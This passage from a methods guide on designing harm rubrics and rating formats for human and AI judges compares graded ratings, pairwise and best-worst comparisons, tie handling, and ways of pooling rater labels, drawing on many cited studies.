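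### Yes-or-no questions

The rewritten harm item can also become three questions:

1. Would at least 1 in 100 healthy adults who followed this reply suffer an injury or illness?
2. Would at least 1 in 100 need treatment by a doctor or nurse, or suffer something worse?
3. Would at least 1 in 100 die or suffer permanent damage?

The level is the number of "yes" answers. Each question tests one boundary, so the answers show which boundary the raters disagree on. A "yes" after a "no" also reveals a mistake that would not be visible in a single label.

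*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared two-level and three-level grading of reports by AI research agents. Agreement between people and AI judges, measured as macro F1 (which averages accuracy-like scores over the labels), was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper attributes the lower agreement with three levels to the ambiguity of partial credit, and the developers of Step-DeepResearch gave the same reason for dropping their middle label. However, random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three, so a good part of the gain may come from having fewer ways to disagree.

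Judges still disagree when a developer splits quality into many small criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of 2,793 judgments of single criteria, for a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest of the three systems they judged and 0.40 for the best. The judges agreed more easily that a poor report missed a criterion than on whether a good report fully met it. Developers usually want to compare good systems, so agreement measured on weak ones will overstate how well judges agree in those comparisons.

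### Few direct trials

Few trials compare bare level names with described levels while keeping everything else the same. The closest one with human raters is Röttger and colleagues' experiment, which had only two labels. More often, researchers write a careful rubric and report how well it worked. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), for example, psychologists and an AI judge scored the same runs of AI agents from 0 to 2, with anchors for the scores and a rule to consider only observable behavior. They gave identical scores on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Nobody scored the items without the anchors, so the high agreement may be due more to easy items than to the anchors.

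*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports one of the few controlled tests on AI judges. Five judges applied existing rubrics to part of three datasets, and the researchers ranked the clauses in each rubric by how often the judges disagreed about them. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed clauses and added pairs of passing and failing examples where suitable ones existed. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

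On SummEval's summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with each other (alpha) by 0.069, while rewriting the control clauses barely changed it. The judges' agreement with human experts didn't improve (estimated change in Kendall's tau −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

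The SummEval result resembles what happened with the UCLA coders. Claude was given the judges' disagreements but no human labels, so it settled each disputed clause by its own interpretation, and the other judges adopted that interpretation. Clarification can bring judges closer to people or to a policy only if it comes from those people or from whoever owns the policy.

Evidence on whether examples alone help is mixed. Han and Kim cite Huynh and colleagues, who found that representative examples and added context tended to improve agreement between people and AI judges, while more complex rubrics reduced it. Han and Kim also report that *ResearchRubrics* found gains from concrete examples but losses when a language model elaborated the criteria. Han and Kim's own trial can't separate these two effects, because only 12 of the 23 disputed clauses received examples. More of the control clauses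 received them (16 of 23), without a clear gain in agreement among the judges on SummEval, so examples don't seem to have caused the improvement seen there with the disputed clauses.

### How long a scale, and in what order

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured absolute agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation:

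| Scale | All items | Toxic language | Sentence similarity | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.862 | 0.905 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.832 | 0.878 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.928 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but each of the other two did best on one kind of item, and each kind had only 25 items. The longest scale also beat the middle one, so results didn't improve steadily as the scales got shorter. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0-to-5 scale. The study therefore compared numerical ranges rather than the number of levels, and it doesn't show whether a developer should use four labels or six.

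A more practical limit on the number of levels is how many boundaries the developer can describe. If nobody can write down what separates "somewhat" from "moderately" harmful, raters cannot apply the difference consistently.

Other details of the layout also change AI judges' scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed one detail of a five-level rubric at a time and counted how many scores differed from the originals. These are the results for two judges on BiGGen-Bench:

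| Change | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| List the levels from 5 down to 1 | 24% | 46% |
| List the levels in random order | 23% | 35% |
| Use letters E to A for the levels | 18% | 31% |
| Use Roman numerals for the levels | 17% | 33% |
| Add a reference answer worth 5 | 46% | 36% |

Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 doesn't change what each number means, unlike the reversal test described earlier. The figures include some changes that would have occurred if the judge had run twice on the same prompt. Most of the changes were small. When GPT-4o changed a score with the levels in descending order, the score moved by 1.2 levels on average.

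The researchers recommend unconventional layouts such as descending order, but the benefit was slight. Across five judges and two datasets with human scores, descending order raised the rank correlation with those scores in 8 of 10 cases, never by more than 0.032. It makes more sense to choose one layout, check it against human labels, and keep it, because any change can shift scores enough to spoil a comparison with earlier results.

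The reference answer looks more useful. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.60 on BiGGen-Bench and 0.63 on FLASK, another benchmark, when the prompt included a full-mark answer and the majority score from three runs was used. Without the reference answer or the repeated runs, it was 0.57 and 0.55. The repeated runs may explain part of the difference. Reference answers worth 1 to 4 were riskier, because several judges then tended to give other replies a score similar to the reference answer's.

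A harm scale has no obvious equivalent of a full-mark answer, because a reply can be harmless in many ways. Adding a single example to a judge's prompt can also shift the scores of unrelated replies. The study began after this happened with an example of a 4-point reply in the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant.

### Locking the rubric and citing evidence

RULERS, a system by Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combines several of these ideas:

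1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with anchors and rules for evidence. The system then locks this version, so that the judge applies exactly the same text to every output.
2. The judge marks each checklist item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites passages in support. A program checks the citations against the output. The marks for each trait are averaged and converted to its scale. Marks of 2, 2, 1 and 1 make 6 of 8 possible points, which is a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.
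3. A regression trained on 200 outputs with human scores combines the trait scores into one number. The system then matches the spread of these numbers to that of the human scores. If people gave 30% of the outputs a 2 or lower, roughly the lowest 30% receive a 2 or lower.

The last step corrects for the judge's thresholds, while the checklist tries to fix the criteria. RULERS agreed best with human scores in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge. The researchers then removed one part at a time. The figures are quadratically weighted kappas with GPT-4o-mini as judge:

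| Version | Essays | Summaries | Learners' essays | Text from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| No locked rubric | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| No cited evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| No matching of the spread | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Plain rubric with the same calibration | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Plain rubric alone | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

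Removing any of the components tested lowered agreement on every dataset, but most of the drops were small compared with their margins of error. Calibration helped the plain rubric, but the full system still did much better on both kinds of essay.

This doesn't prove that locking and evidence caused the difference. The regression had several trait scores with RULERS but one overall score with the plain rubric, so it could learn how much weight human raters give each trait only with RULERS. The versions that removed locking or evidence kept that advantage, and even the version without matching kept the regression. A developer with 200 human scores might get much of the benefit just by having the judge score traits separately and learning the weights.

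CheckEval, an earlier method that turns criteria into checklist questions without calibration, beat the plain rubric in only 9 of the 16 combinations and did worse than it with all four judges on the learners' essays. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that locking preserves any mistake in the original rubric.

### Testing the wording before raters use it

A developer can look for unclear wording before collecting any labels. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose giving varied readers a set of concrete cases and checking whether they apply the text in the same way. Each reader answers two questions about every case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? "Yes" and then "no" counts as 1, "no" and then "yes" as 0, and any other combination as 0.5, because the reader can't tell what the policy implies. If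 $\bar{x}$ is the average over all readers, the disagreement on that case is

$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1 - \bar{x})$$

This is 0 when all readers clearly agree and 1 when they split evenly. It is also 1 when every reader answers 0.5, so a text that confuses everyone counts as ambiguous even though nobody disagrees. The policy's score, called DELTA, is the average over the cases.

To test the new level 1, a developer could ask ten readers whether each of several replies belongs at level 1 or above, and whether it belongs below level 1. If all ten say "level 1 or above" for the blisters case, nine do for a reply that causes a mild rash, and five do for one that causes a day of nausea, the disagreement scores are 0, 0.36 and 1, which average 0.45. The nausea case needs clarifying, perhaps by adding it as an example. The average is useful only for comparing wordings on the same cases with the same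 readers.

Language models can write test cases and simulate how readers would apply a wording to them. Dong and colleagues compared ambiguity scores from such simulations with scores from real readers for 20 university speech policies. Thirty American adults applied each policy to real campus controversies. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.48, which is high enough to find wordings that deserve a closer look but too low to choose between two similar ones. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. For a set of policies that the researchers wrote with a deliberately misleading tone, the direct ratings produced nearly the reverse order.

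A low score means that readers apply the text the same way, but they may still not apply it as its author intended. The author should therefore label the cases too and compare those labels with the readers' labels.

### How anchors fail

Raters may match a reply to an example that it resembles only superficially. A reply that tells a roofer to work in worn-out shoes resembles the advice about running without socks, but it is more dangerous because a fall from a roof can kill. Judges that pull their scores toward the score of a reference answer may be making the same kind of mistake. It helps to explain why each example belongs on its level and to include two examples that look alike but belong on different levels.

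Other cases fall between anchors. A rash that clears up with a cream from a pharmacist isn't clearly level 1 or level 2, since a pharmacist is neither a doctor nor a nurse. *Agent-ValueBench* requires the lower score when two are defensible. Such rules make labels more consistent but also bias them, and on a harm scale this one would make models look safer than they are. Raters also don't all follow the rule equally. The most common disagreement in *Agent-ValueBench* was a human score of 1 and an AI score of 2.

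Examples can also contradict the descriptions. Doshi's rubric puts changing the dose of an existing prescription at level 4. But its borderline example, "You should take a higher dose of your medication", is level 2 or 3, even when the medication is a prescription drug, so a judge can't follow both the description and the example. Rubric writers can catch such conflicts by having someone label the examples using only the descriptions.

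New kinds of output are the most lasting problem for a scale. The rewritten harm scale is written for replies that a person then follows, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that orders the wrong medicine on its own. Röttger and colleagues point out that guidelines never cover everything and that raters fill the gaps with personal judgment. If raters can mark an output as "no level fits", the developer can see the gap, decide how to rate the output and add the case to the rubric. Each addition may move a threshold, so raters need to relabel a sample of older outputs under the new version before anyone compares labels from the two versions.

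## Asking for comparisons instead of ratings

Rater A calls the outputs of severity 3 and 6 "somewhat harmful" and "very harmful", while rater B calls them "not harmful" and "somewhat harmful". If a developer asks which of the two is more harmful, both raters pick the output of severity 6. The question contains no graded word, so they don't need thresholds to answer it. Comparisons also capture a difference missing from B's ratings, since B labels the outputs of severity 1 and 3 "not harmful" but can still tell that the second is worse. A and B give the same answer for all six pairs of the four outputs.

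### What comparisons leave unsettled

Comparisons don't reconcile raters who have different criteria. These raters can still give opposite answers when asked whether the complete guide to dodging train fares or the partial recipe for a poison is more harmful. Naming the criterion in the question can help, so "Which reply could cause the worse injury?" is a safer question than "Which reply is worse?" In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared outputs in 23 cases. They agreed 62.1% of the time on which output they preferred overall, and 92.3% on which one had more of a particular attribute. The researchers had selected the cases and the attributes, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

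Asking for comparisons also doesn't make an inconsistent rater consistent. A rater who misjudges severity by up to 1 point can judge an output of severity 5.5 to be worse than one of severity 6 on Monday and milder on Tuesday.

A comparison also doesn't show whether either output is acceptable. The output with severity 6 is less harmful than the one with severity 8.5, but a developer may not want users to see either. Anthropic's crowdworkers only had to pick the more harmful of two replies. As a result, many of the preferred replies in that dataset are harmful.

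### Pairs, sets of four and rankings

The main drawback of comparing outputs in pairs is the number of comparisons, since *N* outputs form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. The table gives the number of tasks for one pass through 100 outputs. Developers usually want several raters for each task, which multiplies every count in the table.

| Format | The rater's task | Tasks for 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Label one output | 100 |
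| All pairs | Pick the more harmful of two | 4,950 |
| Sample of pairs, with each output in 20 | Pick the more harmful of two | 1,000 |
| Best-worst scaling | Pick the most and the least harmful of four | 150 to 200 |

A perfectly consistent rater could sort the 100 outputs in roughly 660 comparisons by skipping pairs whose order follows from earlier answers. But preferences are sometimes circular, with X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found circular preferences in 10.8% of cases with a small Llama 3 model as judge and in 7.6% with a larger one.

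Most researchers collect comparisons for only a sample of the possible pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) put Chinese paintings in groups of 50 and had art experts compare half of the 1,225 possible pairs in each group. In a simulation, the ranking from half the pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all of them.

Best-worst scaling gets more out of each task. If a rater sees the four outputs from the example and picks 8.5 as the most harmful and 1 as the least, those two choices fix the order of five of the six pairs. Only the order of 3 and 6 remains unknown, and other sets of four can supply it. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, the score comes from simple counting. For harm it would be

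$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most harmful} - \text{times chosen as least harmful}}{\text{times shown}}$$

If an output appears in eight sets, and raters choose it as the most harmful in five and the least harmful in one, it scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The format also works for longer texts. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) used it for whole tweets, and *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gave the task to AI models.

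Ranking four outputs gives the order of all six pairs, and ranking ten gives the order of 45. But the pairs aren't independent, because a rater who misplaces one output gets several of them wrong. Long lists also make AI judges more sensitive to the order of presentation, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). How judges order two outputs can also depend on what else is in the list. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced one of three replies with another, the judges reversed the order of the two unchanged replies in 7% to 17% of cases.

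### Turning choices into scores

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to recover distances from choices. In the simplest version of this model, a rater perceives each output's severity *s* with a random error that has a normal distribution and a typical size of σ. The rater then picks whichever output seems worse at that moment:

$$P(i \text{ judged worse than } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

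Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 1, raters pick an output of severity 6 over one of severity 3 about 98% of the time, but over one of severity 5.5 only 64% of the time. An analyst infers the distances from such percentages. The Bradley-Terry model does the same with a logistic curve instead of the normal one.

Both models therefore depend on raters sometimes disagreeing. If every rater picks an output of severity 6 over one of severity 3, the choices show the order of the two outputs but put no upper limit on the distance between them. Comparisons with outputs of severity 4 and 5 would make it possible to estimate that distance. The scores also have no natural zero, so they don't show where "harmless" ends.

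### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Many developers want to know how much better the preferred output is, which reintroduces graded words such as "much worse." Two raters may agree that an output of severity 6 is worse than one of severity 3 but disagree on whether it is "much worse." A rater who uses the phrase for any gap above 2 points would apply it here, while one who uses it only for gaps above 4 would not.

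Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people compare each pair of replies on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with "better" and "slightly better" in between. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.489 before filtering. The team then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average score near zero raised it to 0.878. Because this filtering removed much of the disagreement, a developer planning a similar project should expect a kappa of about 0.489 from raters.

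Graded comparisons, like ratings, require someone to assign numbers to the words. *Before the Action* (2026), which compares research hypotheses written by AI models, gives the winner 1 point for "significantly better" and 0.75 for a plain win, and the loser gets the rest of the point. A tie is worth 0.5 to each. A model that wins one comparison by a lot and loses two plainly gets 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 points, the same as a model that ties all three. If the judge had a higher threshold for "significantly" and scored the big win as a plain one, the first model would get 1.25 and fall behind. Some training methods also use preference strength and have the same problem.

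### What a tie does to agreement

If raters can call a tie, even a plain comparison involves a threshold, because they must decide how small a difference to ignore, and they can decide differently. Given outputs of severity 5.5 and 6, a rater who ignores any gap below 1 point calls a tie, while one who ignores only gaps below 0.2 points picks the output of severity 6.

Measured agreement depends heavily on whether the analyst counts these ties. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares human votes on chatbot replies with those of AI judges. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support by AI, reports the human results from that paper next to its own results for three AI judges. *ReFigBench* (2026) compares an AI judge with people on reconstructed scientific figures.

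| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| People with people (Zheng and colleagues) | 63% | 81% |
| AI judges with each other (*MindTailor*) | 66% to 76% | 82% to 91% |
| AI judge with people (*ReFigBench*) | 51% to 53% | 72% |

A figure for agreement on comparisons means little without the tie rate, because leaving out ties can raise agreement without making raters better judges. With two possible answers instead of three, raters match more often by luck, and leaving out ties also removes many of the closest pairs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models, and found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% for closely matched pairs.

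Wang and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted raters to look harder for small differences. Raters who see no difference may then pick at random, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that a reward model trained on such random choices will misjudge preference strength. But a tie option can also distort scores. In simulations for *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), the estimates were more precise with a tie option, but they understated the distances between scores because the analysis counted each tie as half a vote for each side.

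The usual remedy is Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a tie as a third outcome:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(r_i + r_j)/2}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j} + \nu\, e^{(r_i + r_j)/2}}$$

The parameter ν measures how readily raters call ties. If ν is 1, raters call a tie a third of the time when two outputs have equal scores, and 18% of the time when the scores are 3 points apart. A single ν for the whole panel fits badly if some raters call ties much more readily than others.

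When raters compare replies for harm, "tie" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that both replies are harmless or that both are dangerous. Wang and colleagues gave raters one extra option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs in which both replies were too bad to be worth comparing. Choosing it requires an absolute judgment of the replies as well as a comparison between them.

### Tests with human raters

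Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the clearest test of best-worst scaling. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one condition they rated each term from −4 to 4, with 20 ratings per term. In the other they picked the most positive and most negative of four terms, and the total number of answers was the same. The researchers repeatedly split each set of answers into random halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two rankings:

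| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many answers as ratings did to reach 0.95. The advantage was largest for the phrases that were hardest to place on a scale. An answer about four terms probably takes longer than a rating of one, so the saving in paid time is likely smaller than 70%, though the researchers didn't measure the effort. Workers who rated the same term twice changed their rating 37% of the time. No worker answered the same best-worst question twice, so the study can't show whether individual workers were more consistent with that method.

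Zhao and colleagues had 15 experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, both rate the paintings from 1 to 5 and compare them with each other. Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. The ratings probably agreed less because five levels can't separate 50 paintings, which leaves many ties. Differences in the experts' strictness can't explain the gap, because strictness doesn't change an expert's ranking. The researchers report that the comparisons still agreed better when they used equal numbers of comparisons and ratings, instead of the full 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings.

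Wang and colleagues' raters first rated the helpfulness of two replies from 0 to 4 and then compared them. The preferences closely followed the differences in ratings (correlation 0.90). But when two replies had the same rating, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, just as B can tell apart two outputs labeled "not harmful". Since the same people had just rated both replies, the ratings and comparisons may agree more here than they would if they came from separate panels.

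The finer distinctions in the preferences didn't produce a better reward model by themselves. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two replies, the best model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, compared with 92.7 for the best one trained from scratch on the preferences. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the preferences reached 93.7, and a further adjustment raised it to 94.1. Ratings and preferences seem to contain somewhat different information, although the gains are small.

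### Tests with AI judges

For AI judges, much of the benefit of comparisons comes from breaking ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate chatbot replies from 0 to 100 and then compare the same replies in 7,000 pairs. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so 59.8% of the pairs tied when rated, while 3.9% tied when compared. With a tie counted as half right, agreement with the reference labels rose from 60.5% for ratings to 80.6% for comparisons. Where the ratings tied but the reference labels favored one reply, the comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could detect differences that didn't show up in its ratings. However, comparing every pair did worse than rating when the task was to pick the best of four replies and Landesberg accounted for the number of tokens used.

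A developer can sometimes get the finer distinctions without any comparisons. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it outputs one, and the average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities, falls between the whole numbers. A judge that gives 60% to a score of 6 and 40% to a score of 7 would output 6, but its weighted score is 6.4. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, tested this on political texts with five open models. Comparisons beat the plain ratings, which bunched around a few numbers, but the weighted ratings did as well as comparisons or better. These are the rank correlations with human judgments for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-72B, with five examples in the prompt:

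| What the model judged | Comparisons | Weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration in survey answers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity of campaign ads | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding in Congress | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The result is more striking because the human judgments were themselves comparisons. However, the method requires the model's probabilities, and many commercial models provide few or none of them.

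Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, measured how well a model orders papers separately from how well its scores work with a fixed cutoff. GPT-4o-mini judged the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, by rating them from 1 to 10 or by comparing them in pairs. The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for ratings and 0.410 for comparisons. But 97% of the ratings fell between 6 and 8. As a result, an acceptance cutoff of 6 rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6 when it was applied to the ratings, compared with 66.4% when it was applied to the scores from comparisons.

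The researchers then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and adjusted each method's cutoff so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers. The ratings now agreed with the reviewers slightly better than the comparisons did (kappa 0.112 against 0.079) and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. The comparisons had helped mainly by correcting a misplaced cutoff, and a developer who knows the right rejection rate can make that correction to the ratings with fewer calls. Both kappas are too low to justify letting this judge accept or reject papers.

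### Swayed by style and order

AI judges are more easily distracted by style when they compare replies than when they rate them. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of replies, rewrote the losing one in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content, and asked four AI judges to evaluate the pairs again. The judges switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of comparisons, while the order of their ratings changed in 9% of cases.

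The coarseness of a 7-point scale would not by itself explain why the ratings changed so little. The ratings still identified replies that broke instructions after the researchers made those replies more assertive, while the comparisons became much less accurate. In a second dataset, both replies followed every instruction, so a tie was the correct result. The judges' ratings tied in 85% to 93% of those cases, and their comparisons in 2% to 7%.

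The same weakness affects judgments of harm. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), AI judges chose the safer of two replies that differed only in an apology at the start of one. Most judges strongly preferred the apologetic reply, choosing it in up to 98% of cases. A developer who trained on such comparisons could teach a model to apologize before giving dangerous instructions. Jeong, Park and colleagues reduced this kind of bias in *The Comparative Trap* (2024) by having the judge reason about each reply separately before comparing them.

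Comparisons are also sensitive to the order in which replies are shown. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that AI judges agreed much better about which systems were stronger when they compared replies than when they scored them. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7 points in 53 published comparisons. Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and to record a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of judgments, and a recorded tie can mean either that the judge found the replies equally good or that its verdict was inconsistent.

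A model may change its verdict when it compares the same two replies again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, though some of this may be because the order of the replies changed between trials.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that such inconsistency is less serious than it looks, because it occurs mostly in close pairs, where a mistake barely affects the overall ranking. *ReFigBench* found a similar pattern. Its AI judge agreed with people on 46.7% of pairs when its scores for the two figures were less than 2 points apart, and on 87% when they were more than 10 points apart. Mistakes on close pairs may matter little when ranking hundreds of outputs, but they are still a problem when choosing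 between two similarly good replies.

### Choosing a format

Ratings suit questions about a limit, such as how many replies could cause an injury that needs treatment. They are also safer when a model under test might learn a style the judge favors. Comparisons suit outputs too similar for a rating scale to distinguish. With human raters, best-worst scaling keeps the number of judgments manageable for short texts, but raters may struggle to keep four long replies in mind at once. With an AI judge, a developer who can read the model's probabilities should try weighted ratings first. Without that access, the developer should show the judge each pair in both orders.

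A developer who needs both a ranking and a cutoff can combine comparisons with ratings. In *SAM Audio* (2025), which evaluates a system that isolates sounds in recordings, raters scored two outputs side by side and then said which they preferred. They agreed with each other more than when they only rated or only compared, but each item took about two minutes, while a comparison alone took one. An output also got lower scores when it appeared beside a better one. Raters should therefore answer an absolute question about a reply before they see the other reply.

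For harm, it may be enough to ask, "Could this reply cause an injury that needs treatment?" If raters have already put 100 replies in order, each rater can find the boundary between yes and no by answering this question for about seven of them, starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. Mistakes are likely near the boundary, so several raters should check the replies on either side of it.

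A and B would still disagree, but about less. If the question were whether an output is at least "very harmful", A would draw the line at severity 5 and B at severity 7. Of the four outputs, they would disagree only about the one with severity 6, and whoever owns the safety policy could settle it by deciding whether that output counts as at least "very harmful".

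## Training on graded labels

If rater A labels an output of severity 5.5 "very harmful" and rater B labels one of severity 6.5 "somewhat harmful", a training pair built from the two labels ranks the less severe output as more harmful. The simplest way to prevent this error is to pair only outputs labeled by the same rater. A would call both outputs "very harmful" and B would call both "somewhat harmful", so neither rater's labels would produce a pair. But many projects have to pool labels because they split the replies to a prompt among several raters or need one score for each output.

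### Pooling labels from several raters

Suppose a third rater, D, has thresholds between those of A and B, at severity 3, 6 and 8.5. All three label the same outputs:

| Severity | A | D | B | Mean | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |

The mean puts the three outputs in the right order, which no single rater's labels do. The majority vote gives the last two the same label because B is outvoted. The mean works here only because all three raters labeled every output. If only A had labeled the first output and only B the second, each of those means would be a single label and the order would be wrong.

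One remedy is to subtract each rater's average from their labels and divide by their standard deviation. On the four outputs from the earlier example, A's labels average 1.5 and B's average 0.75. After rescaling, A's "very harmful" becomes 0.45 and B's "somewhat harmful" becomes 0.30, so the milder output still scores as more harmful, though by much less. Rescaling also assumes that the raters saw equally harmful batches. If one rater was given the worst outputs, that rater would look strict, and rescaling would understate how harmful those outputs were.

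A rater model estimates each rater's thresholds, but even perfect estimates wouldn't correct this pair. A uses "very harmful" for severities from 5 to 8, and B uses "somewhat harmful" for severities from 4 to 7. If outputs are spread evenly over the scale, the output A labeled has a 78% chance of being worse, but in this pair it isn't. The model still lets the developer see the 78% and give the pair less weight than one whose order is certain. Having both raters label both outputs helps more than a better correction, because the model then places each output between 5 and 7 and treats them as equally likely to be the worse one.

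Some developers drop unreliable raters instead, but this can make the panel stricter. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, the more consistent raters were also stricter.

### Keeping every rater's vote

A developer who wants to capture a range of views rather than one written standard can train a model to predict how the raters' votes divide. If three raters choose "moderate" and two choose "severe", the target is 60% "moderate" and 40% "severe".

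Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, tested how much this adds. Five crowdworkers had labeled each comment in a large Instagram dataset as "not cyberbullying", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The researchers studied the 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity level. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of these comments, although their rubric gave an example of each level.

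The main measure was the Brier score, the squared error between the predicted and actual shares of votes. No model could reliably score 0, because five workers are a small sample of all possible workers. The researchers estimated that the best achievable score was 0.069.

| Model | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Same model, with its confidence rescaled | 0.182 | 50% |
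| Same model, with a more flexible adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Same model, with an adjustment fitted to the vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on the vote shares, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence, which requires no information about disagreement. Fitting the adjustment to the vote shares added 9 percentage points, and training the model on them added another 3. Training on the vote shares without the adjustment gave a score of 0.155, worse than adjusting the ordinary model.

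On two other datasets, rescaling confidence again achieved most of the improvement that training on the vote shares did. Rescaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement for irony labels and 27% for a five-level scale of abuse, and training on the vote shares raised these figures to 67% and 32%. Adjustments fitted to the vote shares did no better than simple rescaling on either dataset.

On the Instagram comments, the adjustment worked equally well whether the researchers fitted it to one label per comment or to all five. But a developer still needs several labels per output to check the result.

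Training on the vote shares didn't help with the 487 comments whose most common label was "severe". The models' uncertainty was also a poor guide to which comments had divided the workers. It ranked a disputed comment above an undisputed one only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Modeling each rater separately might improve the results further, but Bisharat and colleagues couldn't test this because the dataset doesn't identify individual workers.

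Rescaling confidence is less useful for a reward model, because dividing every reward by the same number leaves the order of the replies unchanged. It is more useful when someone reads the predicted probabilities, for example when a moderator is deciding what to do about a comment.

### Combining several AI judges

Developers who use several AI judges can learn how much weight to give each one. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* with ten judges, each with its own rubric for a quality such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. Their system learned to predict ratings from a language model that played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a CEO. Each of 2,000 replies had a rating from one randomly chosen character.

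| Method | Share of variation in ratings explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Straight line fitted to a simple score | 0.544 |
| Learned combination | 0.575 to 0.578 |

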